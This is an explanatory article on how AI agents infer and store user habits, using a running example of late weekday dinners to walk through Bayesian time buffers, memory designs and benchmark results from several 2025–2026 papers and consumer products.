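# Agents That Learn User Habits: How Preference Learning Works, Drifts and Fails to Generalise

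## What a habit-learning agent does

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking a table or moving a meeting, and works out the steps itself. Some agents also learn from their user. They record what the user does and how things turn out, infer routines, and change their behaviour to match without being told to. Researchers were building such assistants for office calendars in the early 1990s. In 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI released consumer products with similar aims, and Anthropic began testing one.

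### The late dinners

Suppose a user sets aside 30 minutes to cook dinner on weekdays, but the food is usually late and the user keeps moving the next calendar entry later. After several evenings, the agent starts to reserve 40 minutes for cooking, although the user never asked for the extra ten. This extra time is a buffer, which is time the agent adds to a planned activity because past ones overran.

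The late dinners are a habit. A habit, or routine, is any regularity in what a user does or in how their activities turn out, intended or not. A preference is what the user wants, and a habit may or may not reflect one. This user might want a longer slot, or might rather keep to half an hour and cook something simpler, and the calendar would look the same either way. An agent that lengthens the slot is therefore predicting that dinner will run late again and guessing that the user wants more time for it. The guess can be wrong even if the prediction is right.

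This kind of evidence is called implicit feedback because it comes from a user's actions, edits and outcomes rather than their statements. Dragging a calendar entry is an edit, and a late meal is an outcome. The agent stores what it infers from them in its user model, which is everything it holds about the user and uses to predict what they want. The entry for dinner might be a number (weekday cooking, 40 minutes) or a sentence. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT stores prose. The technology news site The Decoder describes a page where users can read a summary of it, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, and correct individual entries.

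Agents in 2026 run on language models, which are programs that read and write text. A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations, so the agent needs a memory, a store of records and summaries that it carries between sessions.

Users can also tell an agent their preferences directly. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells Google's Gemini assistant to remember that they like window seats. This is a stated rule, unlike the inferred rule about the 40-minute dinner. The distinction dates back to the start of the field, when *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) separated learning by observation from learning by being told.

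A user who states a rule knows that it exists, and its wording gives at least a rough idea of which situations it covers. When an agent infers a rule, it has to work this out itself. A run of late weekday dinners does not show whether the longer slot should also apply at weekends, when there are guests, or to a frozen pizza, and a user who does not know the rule exists cannot help the agent decide.

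Some preferences are partly stated and partly inferred. Meta advertises that its agent, Muse, can act on details a person mentioned only once. If someone mentions that she is off dairy, the agent still has to infer whether she means for this week or for the rest of her life.

### The cycle from observation to action

The process has six steps, and the last leads back to the first.

1. Observe: the agent records the planned slot and the time at which the user actually finished.
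2. Infer: from several such records it concludes that weekday dinners take about 40 minutes.
3. Store: it writes the conclusion into the user model, with or without the evidence behind it.
4. Recall: when it next plans a weekday evening, it retrieves the entry as relevant.
5. Act: it reserves 40 minutes, and may or may not mention the change.
6. Observe the result: dinner ends on time, or runs late again, or the user shortens the slot by hand, and the agent adds this to the record.

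The new record is not quite like the old ones, because it comes from an evening that the agent has already altered.

Systems differ in when they draw the conclusion. Kozierok and Maes's agent stored scheduling situations along with what the user did in each. It made a prediction only when a new meeting came up, using the five most similar stored situations. Google's product works similarly for at least part of its data. Woodward explains that Gemini consults the user's photos and emails to produce a reply and does not train on them directly. An agent built this way need not hold a fixed conclusion about dinner that could go out of date, though old records can still mislead it. Kozierok and Maes limited the number of entries mainly to keep the computation manageable, but added that very old ones "may reflect user preferences and habits which have since changed".

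Different failures occur at different steps of the cycle. Overfitting and false assumptions both occur at inference. The agent overfits when it mistakes an accidental feature of a few evenings, such as a fortnight of unfamiliar recipes, for a lasting pattern. It makes a false assumption when it mistakes a habit for a preference or attributes the delay to the wrong cause. Misapplication occurs at recall, when the agent retrieves the weekday rule for an evening it does not fit, such as one with a takeaway. Staleness develops in storage, when the user's life changes but the entry is not updated. Unannounced change occurs at the action step, when the agent plans differently without telling the user.

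All of these can look the same to the user, who may see only a slot of the wrong length. Telling them apart requires access to the stored entry and the evidence that produced it.

Companies nevertheless expect people to want such agents. An agent with a memory saves its user from repeating explanations, and OpenAI presents ChatGPT's memory as a way for conversations to begin from shared context. An agent can also help before the user thinks to ask. OpenAI's examples for its dots agents include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. Remembering that a user prefers a window seat takes little more than storage, whereas unrequested help depends on predicting what the user would want. That prediction is easy in OpenAI's examples, since nearly everyone wants the $300 back, but it is much less safe to assume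 that a user wants a longer cooking slot.

### From the Calendar Apprentice to consumer agents

Tom Mitchell and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built one of the earliest agents to learn from daily use, the Calendar Apprentice (CAP). A secretary there began using it in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings. The team built it partly because a personal assistant needs knowledge about its user, and writing and maintaining that knowledge by hand for every user is expensive. CAP was an attempt at a "learning apprentice", an assistant that picks up this knowledge continually while the user does ordinary work. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the project in *Communications of the ACM*.

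CAP learned from a calendar in real use, while Kozierok and Maes at MIT tested their agent on simulated meeting requests among a professor, her director and six students. They found that it gradually became more useful. The simulation was probably an easier test than a real office, because the researchers had given each simulated person a regular schedule and preferred meeting times, and derived the responses from those.

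Both programs worked inside a single application. The MIT agent described every situation using 32 fixed details of the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's day and week. This narrowness limited both what the agent could learn and what it could get wrong. It might wrongly predict whether its user would accept a meeting on a Friday afternoon, but it could not infer anything about the user's hobbies.

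Memory in general-purpose chatbots began with rules that users stated. When OpenAI launched the feature for ChatGPT in April 2024, users could ask the chatbot to remember something and carry it into later chats. The products of 2026 go much further.

Google was first, launching Personal Intelligence on 14 January 2026 as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States. It is an optional feature of Gemini, not a separate agent, and it draws on whichever of Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search the user connects. Woodward, the Google vice president who announced it, describes asking about tyres for the family minivan and getting suggestions that took account of road trips Gemini had found in his photos. For a spring holiday, it based its suggestions on the family's interests and past travel. Google's account is that the feature learns users' interests and circumstances, much of it from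 material they did not create for an assistant to read. Woodward also says that it makes mistakes, such as assuming that a parent who photographs their son playing golf is a keen golfer.

Meta's Muse followed in September 2026, first in the United States. It is a full agent that runs on its own computer in the cloud, keeps working after the user closes the app, and can fill in forms or negotiate a bill. Muse draws on its conversations with the user and on any services the user connects, such as email. Meta says it remembers "what matters to a person" and makes suggestions unprompted. The company's examples include turning a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and recalling friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Users can tell it to forget specific things. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million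 downloads in its first two weeks, The Indian Express reported.

OpenAI announced its own agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, initially for subscribers to its more expensive plans. A dot also has its own cloud computer, and at launch it could connect to more than 4,000 apps. It draws on the user's past conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. OpenAI's claims about learning are the broadest of the three. In the Japanese version of its launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), the company says that a dot learns continuously from feedback and picks up more of the user's preferences, way of thinking and expected standard of work the longer the two work together.

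In December OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. By then users could connect email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or Apple's iCloud, and share health and financial information. OpenAI also said dots had become better at remembering how a user likes to work, but gave no measurement. Users have less control over what a dot retains than they have with Muse's "forget" command. They can ask a dot not to use certain information, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that they cannot delete an individual memory and must delete the whole dot to clear the context it has retained.

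In October, between the two OpenAI announcements, Anthropic opened a waitlist for Claude Duet, a research preview for its subscribers in the United States. Duet checks the user's connected accounts every few hours and sends a daily briefing. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet carries over memory and preferences from the user's existing Claude account, and that Anthropic concedes the agent can misjudge urgency or misread context. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* lists Google's Gemini Spark, Apple's redesigned Siri and an agent from the start-up Instinct among its competitors.

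The makers of these products mostly describe remembering facts and tastes and watching for events such as a price change. Their closest examples to the late dinners concern exercise. Meta mentions adjusting a training plan as the rest of a person's life shifts, and OpenAI mentions a dot that might suggest a better time for a run when the user's schedule changes. According to The Indian Express, a dot with no task in hand does background research in a read-only mode, so in that mode it could register a string of late dinners but could not move the calendar entry. That restriction would not prevent it from allowing 40 minutes the next time the user asked for a plan of the evening.

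## From repeated delays to a time buffer: how an adjustment is calculated

Suppose the agent has records of six weekday dinners. The user planned 30 minutes for each, and the dinners overran by 8, 12, 5, 15, 10 and 10 minutes. The average overrun is 10 minutes, so an agent that simply adds the average will reserve 40 minutes next time.

The average doesn't show whether it is based on one dinner or six, which is a problem for an agent that starts adjusting early. It also gives only the usual delay, while the agent has to decide how much time to set aside, which depends on how much the user minds being late.

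### Starting from no overrun

After the first dinner, the plain average would already be 8 minutes, although a single delay may have a one-off cause. A Bayesian estimate changes less after one record because it starts from a prior, an assumption about the user, and updates it with each new record.

Here the agent might start by assuming that the user plans accurately. The prior is then a bell curve centred on an overrun of zero, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the centre) of 5 minutes. The agent also needs an estimate of how much individual dinners vary around the user's typical overrun. This example uses a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 12, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 minutes, close to that of the six records.

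Each piece of evidence gets a weight of one divided by its variance, so it counts for less the more it scatters. The prior has a variance of 25 and a weight of 1/25, or 0.04. Each dinner has a weight of 1/12, and six of them together have 0.5. The estimate is the weighted average of the prior mean and the observed mean:

(0.04 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) / (0.04 + 0.5) = 9.26, or about 9.3 minutes.

With these numbers, the prior has the same weight as 12/25, or 0.48, of a dinner. The agent in effect adds about half an imaginary dinner that finished on time and divides the 60 minutes by 6.48 instead of 6.

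| Dinners so far | Latest overrun | Plain average | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the starting assumption. It reduces the estimate by a third after one dinner but by only 7% after six, because the starting assumption keeps the same weight while the weight of the records grows.

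A prior this loose gives only modest protection. If the first dinner had been 40 minutes late, the estimate would still have jumped to 27 minutes. A designer who wants more caution can tighten the prior. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 minutes counts as much as three dinners, and the six records then give an estimate of only 6.7 minutes. However, the agent also learns more slowly. If dinners run 10 minutes late on average, its estimate will still be only about 8.7 minutes after twenty of them. The designer can't tell from this user's record which prior is right and so has to choose one, perhaps from other users' data.

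Shrinkage also reduces only the effect of random variation. If unfamiliar recipes had made all six dinners late, the formula would still count them as six separate pieces of evidence. It also gives a dinner from last winter the same weight as yesterday's.

### From an estimate to a buffer

If the agent adds 9.3 minutes to the slot, dinner will still run late about half the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of the errors. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) notes that any single-number forecast is a decision, and the best number depends on the losses from being wrong.

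Say that every minute of lateness costs the user three times as much as a spare minute at the end of the slot. The agent can then ask whether one more minute of buffer is worth adding. If dinner would have overrun the existing buffer, the extra minute saves 3 units of cost. If dinner would have finished in time anyway, the minute goes to waste and costs 1 unit. Let p be the probability that dinner finishes within the buffer. The extra minute pays for itself as long as

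3 × (1 − p) > 1 × p,

which holds until p reaches 3/4. The right buffer is therefore the 75th percentile of the predicted overruns, the length that three dinners in four should stay within. In general the percentile is the cost of a late minute divided by the cost of a late minute plus the cost of a spare one.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the result formally and traces it to textbooks of the 1960s. The simple rule assumes that each extra minute does the same harm, so ten minutes late is ten times as bad as one. It would not fit an evening when the user has a train to catch, because the first few minutes of delay might do no harm and the next might make them miss it.

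To find the percentile, the agent needs a range of likely overruns for the next dinner. Two kinds of uncertainty go into it. Single dinners vary, with a variance of 12, and the agent is still slightly unsure of the user's typical overrun, with a variance of 1/0.54, or 1.85. Together they make 13.85, which is a standard deviation of 3.72 minutes. The 75th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.674 standard deviations above its centre, so the buffer is

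9.26 + 0.674 × 3.72 = 11.8 minutes.

The agent should reserve about 42 minutes. On the six recorded evenings, the total penalty for lateness and spare time would have been 35 units with a buffer of 9.3 minutes, 28 with 10 minutes, and about 24 with 11.8 minutes. This comparison only checks the arithmetic, because the buffer was calculated from the same dinners.

Researchers who build robots to work alongside people use the same two quantities. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes a planner that takes in how long a worker should need for a task and how much that time is likely to vary, given the worker's experience. Two cooks with the same average overrun would need different buffers if one cook's overruns varied more.

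### The cost ratio is a guess about the user

The three-to-one ratio did not come from the dinners. The same six records give very different buffers under other ratios:

| Cost of a late minute compared with a spare one | Percentile | Buffer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One third as much | 25th | 6.7 |
| The same | 50th | 9.3 |
| Three times as much | 75th | 11.8 |
| Nine times as much | 90th | 14.0 |

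The buffer more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, whereas the prior moved the estimate by less than a minute. So the number with the most effect on the buffer has the least evidence behind it. A user who has a call straight after dinner may want the 14-minute buffer. Someone who resents 15 idle minutes may want fewer than 7, and the same person's preference could change from one evening to the next.

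*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) ties the percentile to the forecast user's costs. It gives the electricity grid as an application, where operators have to decide how much reserve to hold and can put a price on both reserve power and a shortage. A late dinner has no such price, so someone has to decide how much weight to give being late against being early, and in a commercial product that may well be the company. Uber's system for predicting arrival times had an adjustable weight for late against early errors. According to *DeeprETA* (2022), this let Uber fit its predictions to "diverse business goals". The average error mattered for calculating fares, while for deliveries Uber also watched the extreme errors that annoy customers.

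Making the buffer more cautious makes it less accurate as a prediction. In tests on a retailer's orders, *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026) found that putting more weight on late errors caught more late deliveries but predicted the exact delivery day less often. Similarly, 11.8 minutes is a better buffer than 9.3 but a worse estimate of the overrun. An agent that stores only "weekday cooking, 42 minutes" doesn't separate the expected duration from the buffer. It might later tell the user that dinner usually takes 42 minutes, which is false, or treat the 42 as an observed duration and add a second buffer.

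Gneiting shows that a comparison of forecasts can mislead if nobody specifies beforehand how errors will be scored. He simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. One knew the process behind the price and always forecast its true mean. A "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, against 0.97 for the informed forecaster. When he divided each error by the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average error. Readers would likewise need to know how errors were scored before accepting a company's claim that its agent predicts cooking times accurately.

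### Leaving the sum to a language model

An agent that runs on a language model may skip this arithmetic and choose a buffer after reading the past delays as text. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this sensibly, using simulated computer maintenance instead of household routines. The agent started one of three jobs on a server cluster, with average durations of 35, 45 and 55 seconds, and chose how long to wait before checking whether the job was done. In each new round, it received a summary of the previous one, with the time taken and the number of checks. The score penalised extra checks and time lost after the job had finished.

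Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long safety margins and shortened them over a dozen rounds. GPT-5.1 started close to the right waits and changed little, apparently because it could already estimate each job's duration from the command. That initial estimate serves as the model's prior. Qwen3-next, a smaller model, waited 60 seconds every time, which was long enough for the jobs in the test, so it scored competitively without learning anything.

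For the cooking slot, the Qwen result implies that a run of punctual dinners does not show that an agent has learned the habit, because a fixed 12-minute buffer would look just as good as a learned one until the user's dinners changed. The other models did trim their buffers, but this is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the prompt told them to start cautiously and then reduce the wait. She and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their simulation leaves out much of the noise of a real system.

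### Finding the routine in an activity log

The calculation so far assumes that the six dinners belong to the same routine. In a real log, they would be mixed in with hundreds of other entries, and the agent would have to work out which entries belonged to that routine and when it applied.

In *PersonalAlign*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this task and a memory system to attempt it. Their data came from phone records that Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected for *FingerTip 20K* from 95 people in mainland China, two thirds of them students. The app recorded people only when they chose to start it. Before doing something on their phone, participants typed their intention in a sentence and chose a type of location, then carried out the task while the app recorded their screen and taps. They could submit up to 12 entries a day for a month.

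A count from such a log measures how often people reported doing something, which may differ from how often they did it. A habit too trivial to write down will look rare. But participants also stated what they were trying to do, so the researchers did not have to guess their goals from the taps.

Yang and colleagues first tried to predict each person's next intention from their profile, the time, the location type and up to 20 recent intentions. The best general-purpose model they tested got 12.8% right, and human annotators got 30.3% right on a sample of the same material. Training a small model on the participants' records raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 26.0%. Even so, most of what the participants did with their phones was hard to predict from this information.

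Lyu and colleagues therefore looked for the part that was predictable. They took 91 of the users, treated the first 80% of each person's record as history, and searched the remaining 20% for actions that the history could have predicted. They compared each new entry with the ten most similar old ones and scored it on three things:

- how close the old entries were to it in meaning;
- how regular their times of day were in relation to the new entry;
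- how regular their types of location were.

Frequency affects the score through the ten comparisons, since an action with only one or two precedents will have a low average similarity. The researchers weighted similarity of meaning ten times as heavily as either time or location. Their printed formula adds the scatter in times and locations to the score, which is probably a mistake, because in the text they treat low scatter as the sign of a routine.

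Student annotators then checked the candidates and labelled 775 entries as preferences and 215 as routines. Lyu and colleagues use "preference" to mean a choice the user has made repeatedly, such as shopping in one particular app, though strictly speaking that is a habit. A routine had to recur in nearly the same form and be predictable enough, especially from the time and location, for an agent to suggest it without being asked. Signing in to apps made up 14.6% of the routines, and setting alarms, checking the weather and tracking workouts made up about 9% each. Some users had no clear routine at all.

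The memory system, HIM-Agent, has to find such patterns without annotators. Each day it merges new records into groups of similar ones, comparing the wording of the request and the sequence of taps. It then gives each group a confidence score based on how stable the time and location are, how many records it contains and how alike they are. Groups that score above 0.6 become routines, and the system stores a typical instruction for each, along with its most common time and location.

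For the late dinners, such an entry might read "start cooking, around 18:30, at home". The agent would then know when to expect the routine and could calculate a buffer from the overruns in that group. If the agent had grouped weekend roasts with weekday pasta, it could still calculate a buffer, but the result would suit neither kind of meal.

The benchmark tested suggestions at the 215 routine moments and at 100 others when the user needed no help. GPT-5.1, working from recent records, made a suggestion at about 78% of the routine moments and at 62 of the 100 others. With HIM-Agent's memory, it made one at 81.4% of the routine moments and at 49 of the others. When the researchers removed the time and location filter, unneeded suggestions rose to nearly 70. Of the five other models in the main comparison, four made a suggestion at 94 or more of the 100 moments when none was needed. The fifth,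 GUI-Owl, made far fewer unneeded suggestions but missed more than two fifths of the routines.

Suggestions could be well timed and still not match what the user intended. Another language model judged whether each one did, and passed 36.3% with HIM-Agent, up from 32.0% without it.

The paper's reported improvement of 7.3 points in proactive performance should be about 5 points. It refers to precision, the share of suggestions that came at a routine moment, which rose to 78.1% from a reported baseline of 70.8%. Lyu and colleagues give that baseline as 73.1% in another table, and their counts of hits and false alarms imply the same figure. Their F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, is not very informative either, because an agent that made a suggestion at every moment would score 81.1% on this test, higher than HIM-Agent's 79.7%.

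Precision would also be much lower in daily use. Routine moments made up two thirds of the test, but most moments in a day call for no suggestion. If only one moment in ten called for one, and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 16% of HIM-Agent's suggestions would come at the right time. The 0.6 threshold therefore implicitly weighs the annoyance of a needless suggestion against the loss of a useful one. Lyu and colleagues tested only suggestions, and a needless change to a user's calendar would presumably be more annoying.

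The memory has also been tested on only one dataset. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the method performs poorly for new users who have little history.

### Thirty days of one person's sleep

In August 2026, Harvard researchers Rezaee and Boccagno let an agent act on what it found in one person's records. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes how they connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to Home Assistant, a free home-automation program, to adjust the bedtime and daytime reminders on the user's phone. The agent could write its own rules, whereas most systems of this kind follow rules that researchers write in advance, such as sending a prompt after 20 minutes of sitting still.

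The user was Rezaee, the first author. Each time it ran, the agent reviewed the previous 30 days of data on sleep, steps, phone and television use, and bedtime routines. It followed a plain-text instruction file that set out what to examine and which changes it could make. It could add, alter, keep or remove reminders, up to three a day, to support the sleep goal the user had entered. It then logged the evidence, the decision and the reasons.

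The instructions also required the agent to consider how much data was available and when it was collected, so that a lack of data would not by itself trigger a change. Each log listed what data was missing. This requirement acts somewhat like a prior, since the existing reminders stay as they are until there is enough evidence against them. But Rezaee and Boccagno give no numerical threshold, so the agent had to judge each time whether the evidence was enough.

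The system ran eight times between 14 and 20 August. In the first three runs, the agent found the patterns unclear or the data insufficient, and changed nothing. In the fourth run, on 16 August, it found that days with fewer steps had repeatedly coincided with shorter sleep, and it added an afternoon reminder to take a walk. In the last four runs, it kept the reminder and changed nothing else, because too little time had passed to judge the reminder's effect and no clearer pattern had appeared.

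The timing of the change is a little odd. Thirty-day windows that end a day apart share 29 days, so on 16 August the agent had almost the same evidence as the day before, when it made no change. Either the pattern was borderline and one more night was enough to trigger the change, or the agent interpreted nearly identical data differently. Running it several times on the same 30 days would help distinguish these explanations. Because the windows overlap, the eight runs are also far from eight independent tests of the agent's judgement.

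The link between steps and sleep might have been a coincidence, given how many pairs of measurements the agent could compare, or a busy day at work might have reduced both. Rezaee and Boccagno state that the study does not show that the reminder improved sleep or that adding it was the right decision. They set out to test whether the system could collect the data, make a decision, change a reminder and keep a readable record without anyone starting it by hand, and a single participant is enough for that.

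Even one person could provide better evidence about the reminder if the agent decided at random each afternoon whether to send it and, after some months, compared the nights that followed a reminder with those that didn't. Researchers already randomise phone prompts in trials. The result would still apply only to that person. Rezaee had also helped to build the system and checked its logs every day, so his experience is weak evidence of how it would work for someone who had simply installed it.

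## How language-model agents store and recall what they infer about a user

Most agents that run on language models store their user model as text, such as "weekday dinners take about 40 minutes", rather than as figures like those behind the cooking buffer. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists extracted facts, notes and summaries among the forms this text usually takes.

Storing inferred preferences as text has practical advantages. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that adjusting a model's internal parameters for every user would be expensive and could undo the safety testing done before release. A written description also works with any model, and the user can read and correct it, but it contains only what the agent wrote down.

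### From six dinners to one sentence

The agent first extracts a claim from the record. From the six late dinners, it might write that weekday cooking takes about 40 minutes. This note keeps the average but omits the number of dinners and how much the overruns varied, so the agent can no longer work out a buffer from it. It also omits the circumstances, such as a run of unfamiliar recipes.

Extraction can also add claims that the record doesn't support. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to extract preferences from conversations. On test examples labelled by a larger model, it found 97.5% of the preferences, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct. They accepted this because they expected later steps to filter out the extra preferences.

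The agent then has to merge the new claim with older ones. If the next dinner finishes on time, the average drops from 40 minutes to about 39 if it was based on six dinners, but to 35 if it was based on one. The stored sentence doesn't include the number of dinners, so the language model can only estimate how far to move the figure. Many systems overwrite or delete the old entry. According to Lu and colleagues, this erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has asked the agent to stop using. Systems that keep both entries store a contradiction, with no sign of which entry is current.

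For each new task, the agent retrieves the entries that seem relevant, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Hao and colleagues' system collects up to 64 candidates this way and passes the best three to the language model. However, an entry can be relevant without resembling the request. If the user asks for a time to phone a friend tonight, the search may miss the entry about cooking, even though dinner determines when the call can start.

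Finally, the agent puts the retrieved text into the prompt that produces its plan. Gao and colleagues' prompt describes the user's preference as one "which must be used when generating the response", which turns an uncertain inference into an order. But Hao and colleagues found that their agent, which ran on a fairly small model, often failed to follow stored "when this, do that" rules and followed summaries in ordinary prose more readily. The wording of an entry can therefore change the plan even when the evidence behind it stays the same.

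### Inferring a preference from edits

Gao and colleagues worked with writing assistants, whose users often correct a draft before using it. In each round of their setting, called PRELUDE, the agent receives a context, such as a document to summarise, and writes a response, which the user then edits. PRELUDE measures the edit by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The agent tries to keep the total low over all rounds, and it learns only while in use. PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference, which can be put into words, drives all the edits.

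Their method, CIPHER, handles each round as follows:

1. It finds the past contexts most similar to the new one, along with the preference it inferred for each.
2. If it has found several, it asks the language model to combine their preferences into one description.
3. It writes the response with that description in the prompt.
4. It compares the response with the user's edited version. If the user changed a lot, it asks the language model which preference would explain the edits and stores the answer with the context. If the user changed little or nothing, it stores the description it has just used.

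The user might extend a 30-minute cooking slot to 45 minutes. The agent could then store "prefers generous cooking time" with a description of that evening and recall the preference on similar evenings.

Gao and colleagues treat lightly edited drafts separately because a language model given no edits would infer that the user had no preference. However, this means the agent treats a lack of edits as confirmation. If a user never bothers to shorten a 40-minute slot, the agent stores another copy of the entry every evening. A later search might return five matching entries that all come from a single edit.

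The researchers tested CIPHER on writing summaries and emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 served as both the agent and the simulated user. The user preferred different styles for documents from different sources, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a tweet with emojis for scientific abstracts. The agent wasn't told the source and had to infer from the text which documents came from the same one.

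Edits to the summaries totalled 48,269 tokens with an agent that learned nothing and 32,974 with the best version of CIPHER, a reduction of 31%. On emails, the total fell by 73%, from 31,103 to 8,391. With an agent that received the true preference each time, the totals were only 6,573 on summaries and 1,851 on emails, so CIPHER was still far from the best possible result, especially on summaries.

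The researchers also showed the agent the five most relevant past edits without having it infer a preference from them. This helped on summaries but made little difference on emails. Two other agents inferred a single preference for documents from every source. They did better than an agent with no learning on emails but worse on summaries, with 57,915 and 65,218 tokens of edits. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single description pushes the model harder towards one style, so a mismatch does more harm. If the same holds for calendars, storing "cooking takes 40 minutes" without "on weekdays" could be worse than storing nothing about cooking.

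An agent could need fewer edits without having identified the user's preference. The researchers checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preference than to those of the other document sources. The version of CIPHER that needed the fewest edits on emails passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Perhaps the four email styles overlapped enough for a wrong description to help. Similarly, a user might stop correcting the cooking slot even though the agent has inferred the wrong reason for making it longer.

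Evidence from people is limited. Three people edited a small set of summaries and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference. The researchers had given them the preference to enforce, so this doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn their own preferences.

### Steering retrieval with numbers

Vector-Adapted Retrieval Scoring (VARS), a method from Hao and colleagues, stores each preference as a text card with a condition and an action, such as "cooking on a weekday evening" and "allow 40 minutes". It also keeps a numerical user state that influences which cards the agent recalls.

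Up to ten cards skip retrieval and go into every prompt. A card qualifies if its condition contains a word such as "always", or if the condition has fewer than three words and no specialist term. This is a crude test of scope. A card with the condition "cooking dinner" would qualify unless the system recognised one of the words as specialist, and its 40-minute rule would then go into every prompt.

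For the remaining cards, the system keeps two vectors per user, each a list of 256 numbers. The long-term vector persists across sessions, while the short-term one starts again from zero each time. Every card has a vector of the same kind, and its score is

relevance to the request + (2 × long-term vector + 5 × short-term vector) · card vector.

The dot denotes the dot product, which grows as the two vectors point in more similar directions, so the system favours cards like those that seemed to help this user before.

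To judge whether a card helped, the system looks for keywords in the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower the reward towards −1, and "thanks" or "continue" raise it towards 1. The update is then

change in vector = learning rate × share of credit × (reward − user's usual reward) × (average of the cards used − average expected from the scores).

An unusually good reward moves the vectors towards the cards the agent used, and a poor one moves them away. The share of credit is a rough guess at whether retrieval was responsible. When the user complains, it is 0.9 if no stored card resembled the request, but 0.2 if a relevant card was in the prompt, since the error then more likely came from the language model. The researchers acknowledge that the signal is weak. For example, a user who politely thanks the agent for an evening plan with cooking at the wrong time would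 strengthen the card behind it.

The test used 60 simulated users with an average of 43 style preferences each, such as how much working to show in algebra. Each user went through 60 sessions of mathematics and programming tasks with up to ten turns.

| Agent's memory | Tasks solved (%) | Sessions that ran out of turns (%) | User's text per session (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARS | 55.2 | 26.4 | 193.6 |
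| Written summary of each session | 54.4 | 28.8 | 207.5 |
| None | 54.3 | 29.2 | 232.9 |
| Full history | 52.4 | 31.4 | 213.7 |
| Retrieved cards, no user vectors | 52.0 | 44.3 | 188.4 |
| All extracted preferences | 50.9 | 33.4 | 226.8 |

With three of the five kinds of memory, the agent solved fewer tasks than it did with no memory at all. It solved the most with VARS, but the lead over written summaries could easily be chance (p = 0.276). Hao and colleagues see the main benefit as efficiency, because fewer sessions ran out of turns (p = 0.046) and users had to write less (p = 0.021). These p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would raise 0.046 to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Users also wrote slightly less with retrieval without the vectors than with VARS, which contradicts the paper's statement that VARS leads on all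 three measures.

The largest difference in the table is between retrieval with the user vectors, where 26.4% of sessions ran out of turns, and retrieval without them, where 44.3% did. The long-term vector seems unlikely to have caused much of this difference, because its average length after 60 sessions was only 0.0033. If the card vectors have a length of about one, as is common for embeddings, the long-term vector could change a card's score by less than 0.01, whereas halving a card's estimated probability of being relevant changes it by about 0.7. The long-term vector could therefore reorder only cards that were almost tied. The short-term vector has more weight and may have contributed more, but it can't retain a habit from one week to the next.

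Users with similar preferences did not have noticeably similar long-term vectors. The correlation between preference similarity and vector similarity was 0.04, although the quarter of user pairs with the most shared preferences had slightly more similar vectors than the quarter with the fewest. In a smaller test with a stronger model, the agent solved 74% of tasks with both vectors and 70% with neither, a difference of six sessions in 150.

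### Storing beliefs with their support

Lu and colleagues try to restore what ordinary entries leave out. Their system, HabitusMem, writes each belief about the user as a line of text with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The entry for the late dinners might be:

*weekday dinners overrun by about 10 minutes | evidence: six calendar records | scope: cooking at home | status: active*

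The status can also be "superseded", when a later preference has replaced the claim, or "retracted", when the user has asked the agent to stop using it.

HabitusMem's design follows a Bayesian model similar to the one used for the overrun estimate, except that it also allows the user's preferences to change between observations. But HabitusMem doesn't calculate probabilities. A language model trained for the purpose, called the writer, produces the records directly, and another model has to estimate how strong the evidence from six calendar records is.

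The writer also avoids some of the losses from merging because it composes the memory from the raw history for each new request, so mistakes in one summary don't carry over to the next. This takes an extra pass through a language model each time, and a long history may not fit in the model's context window.

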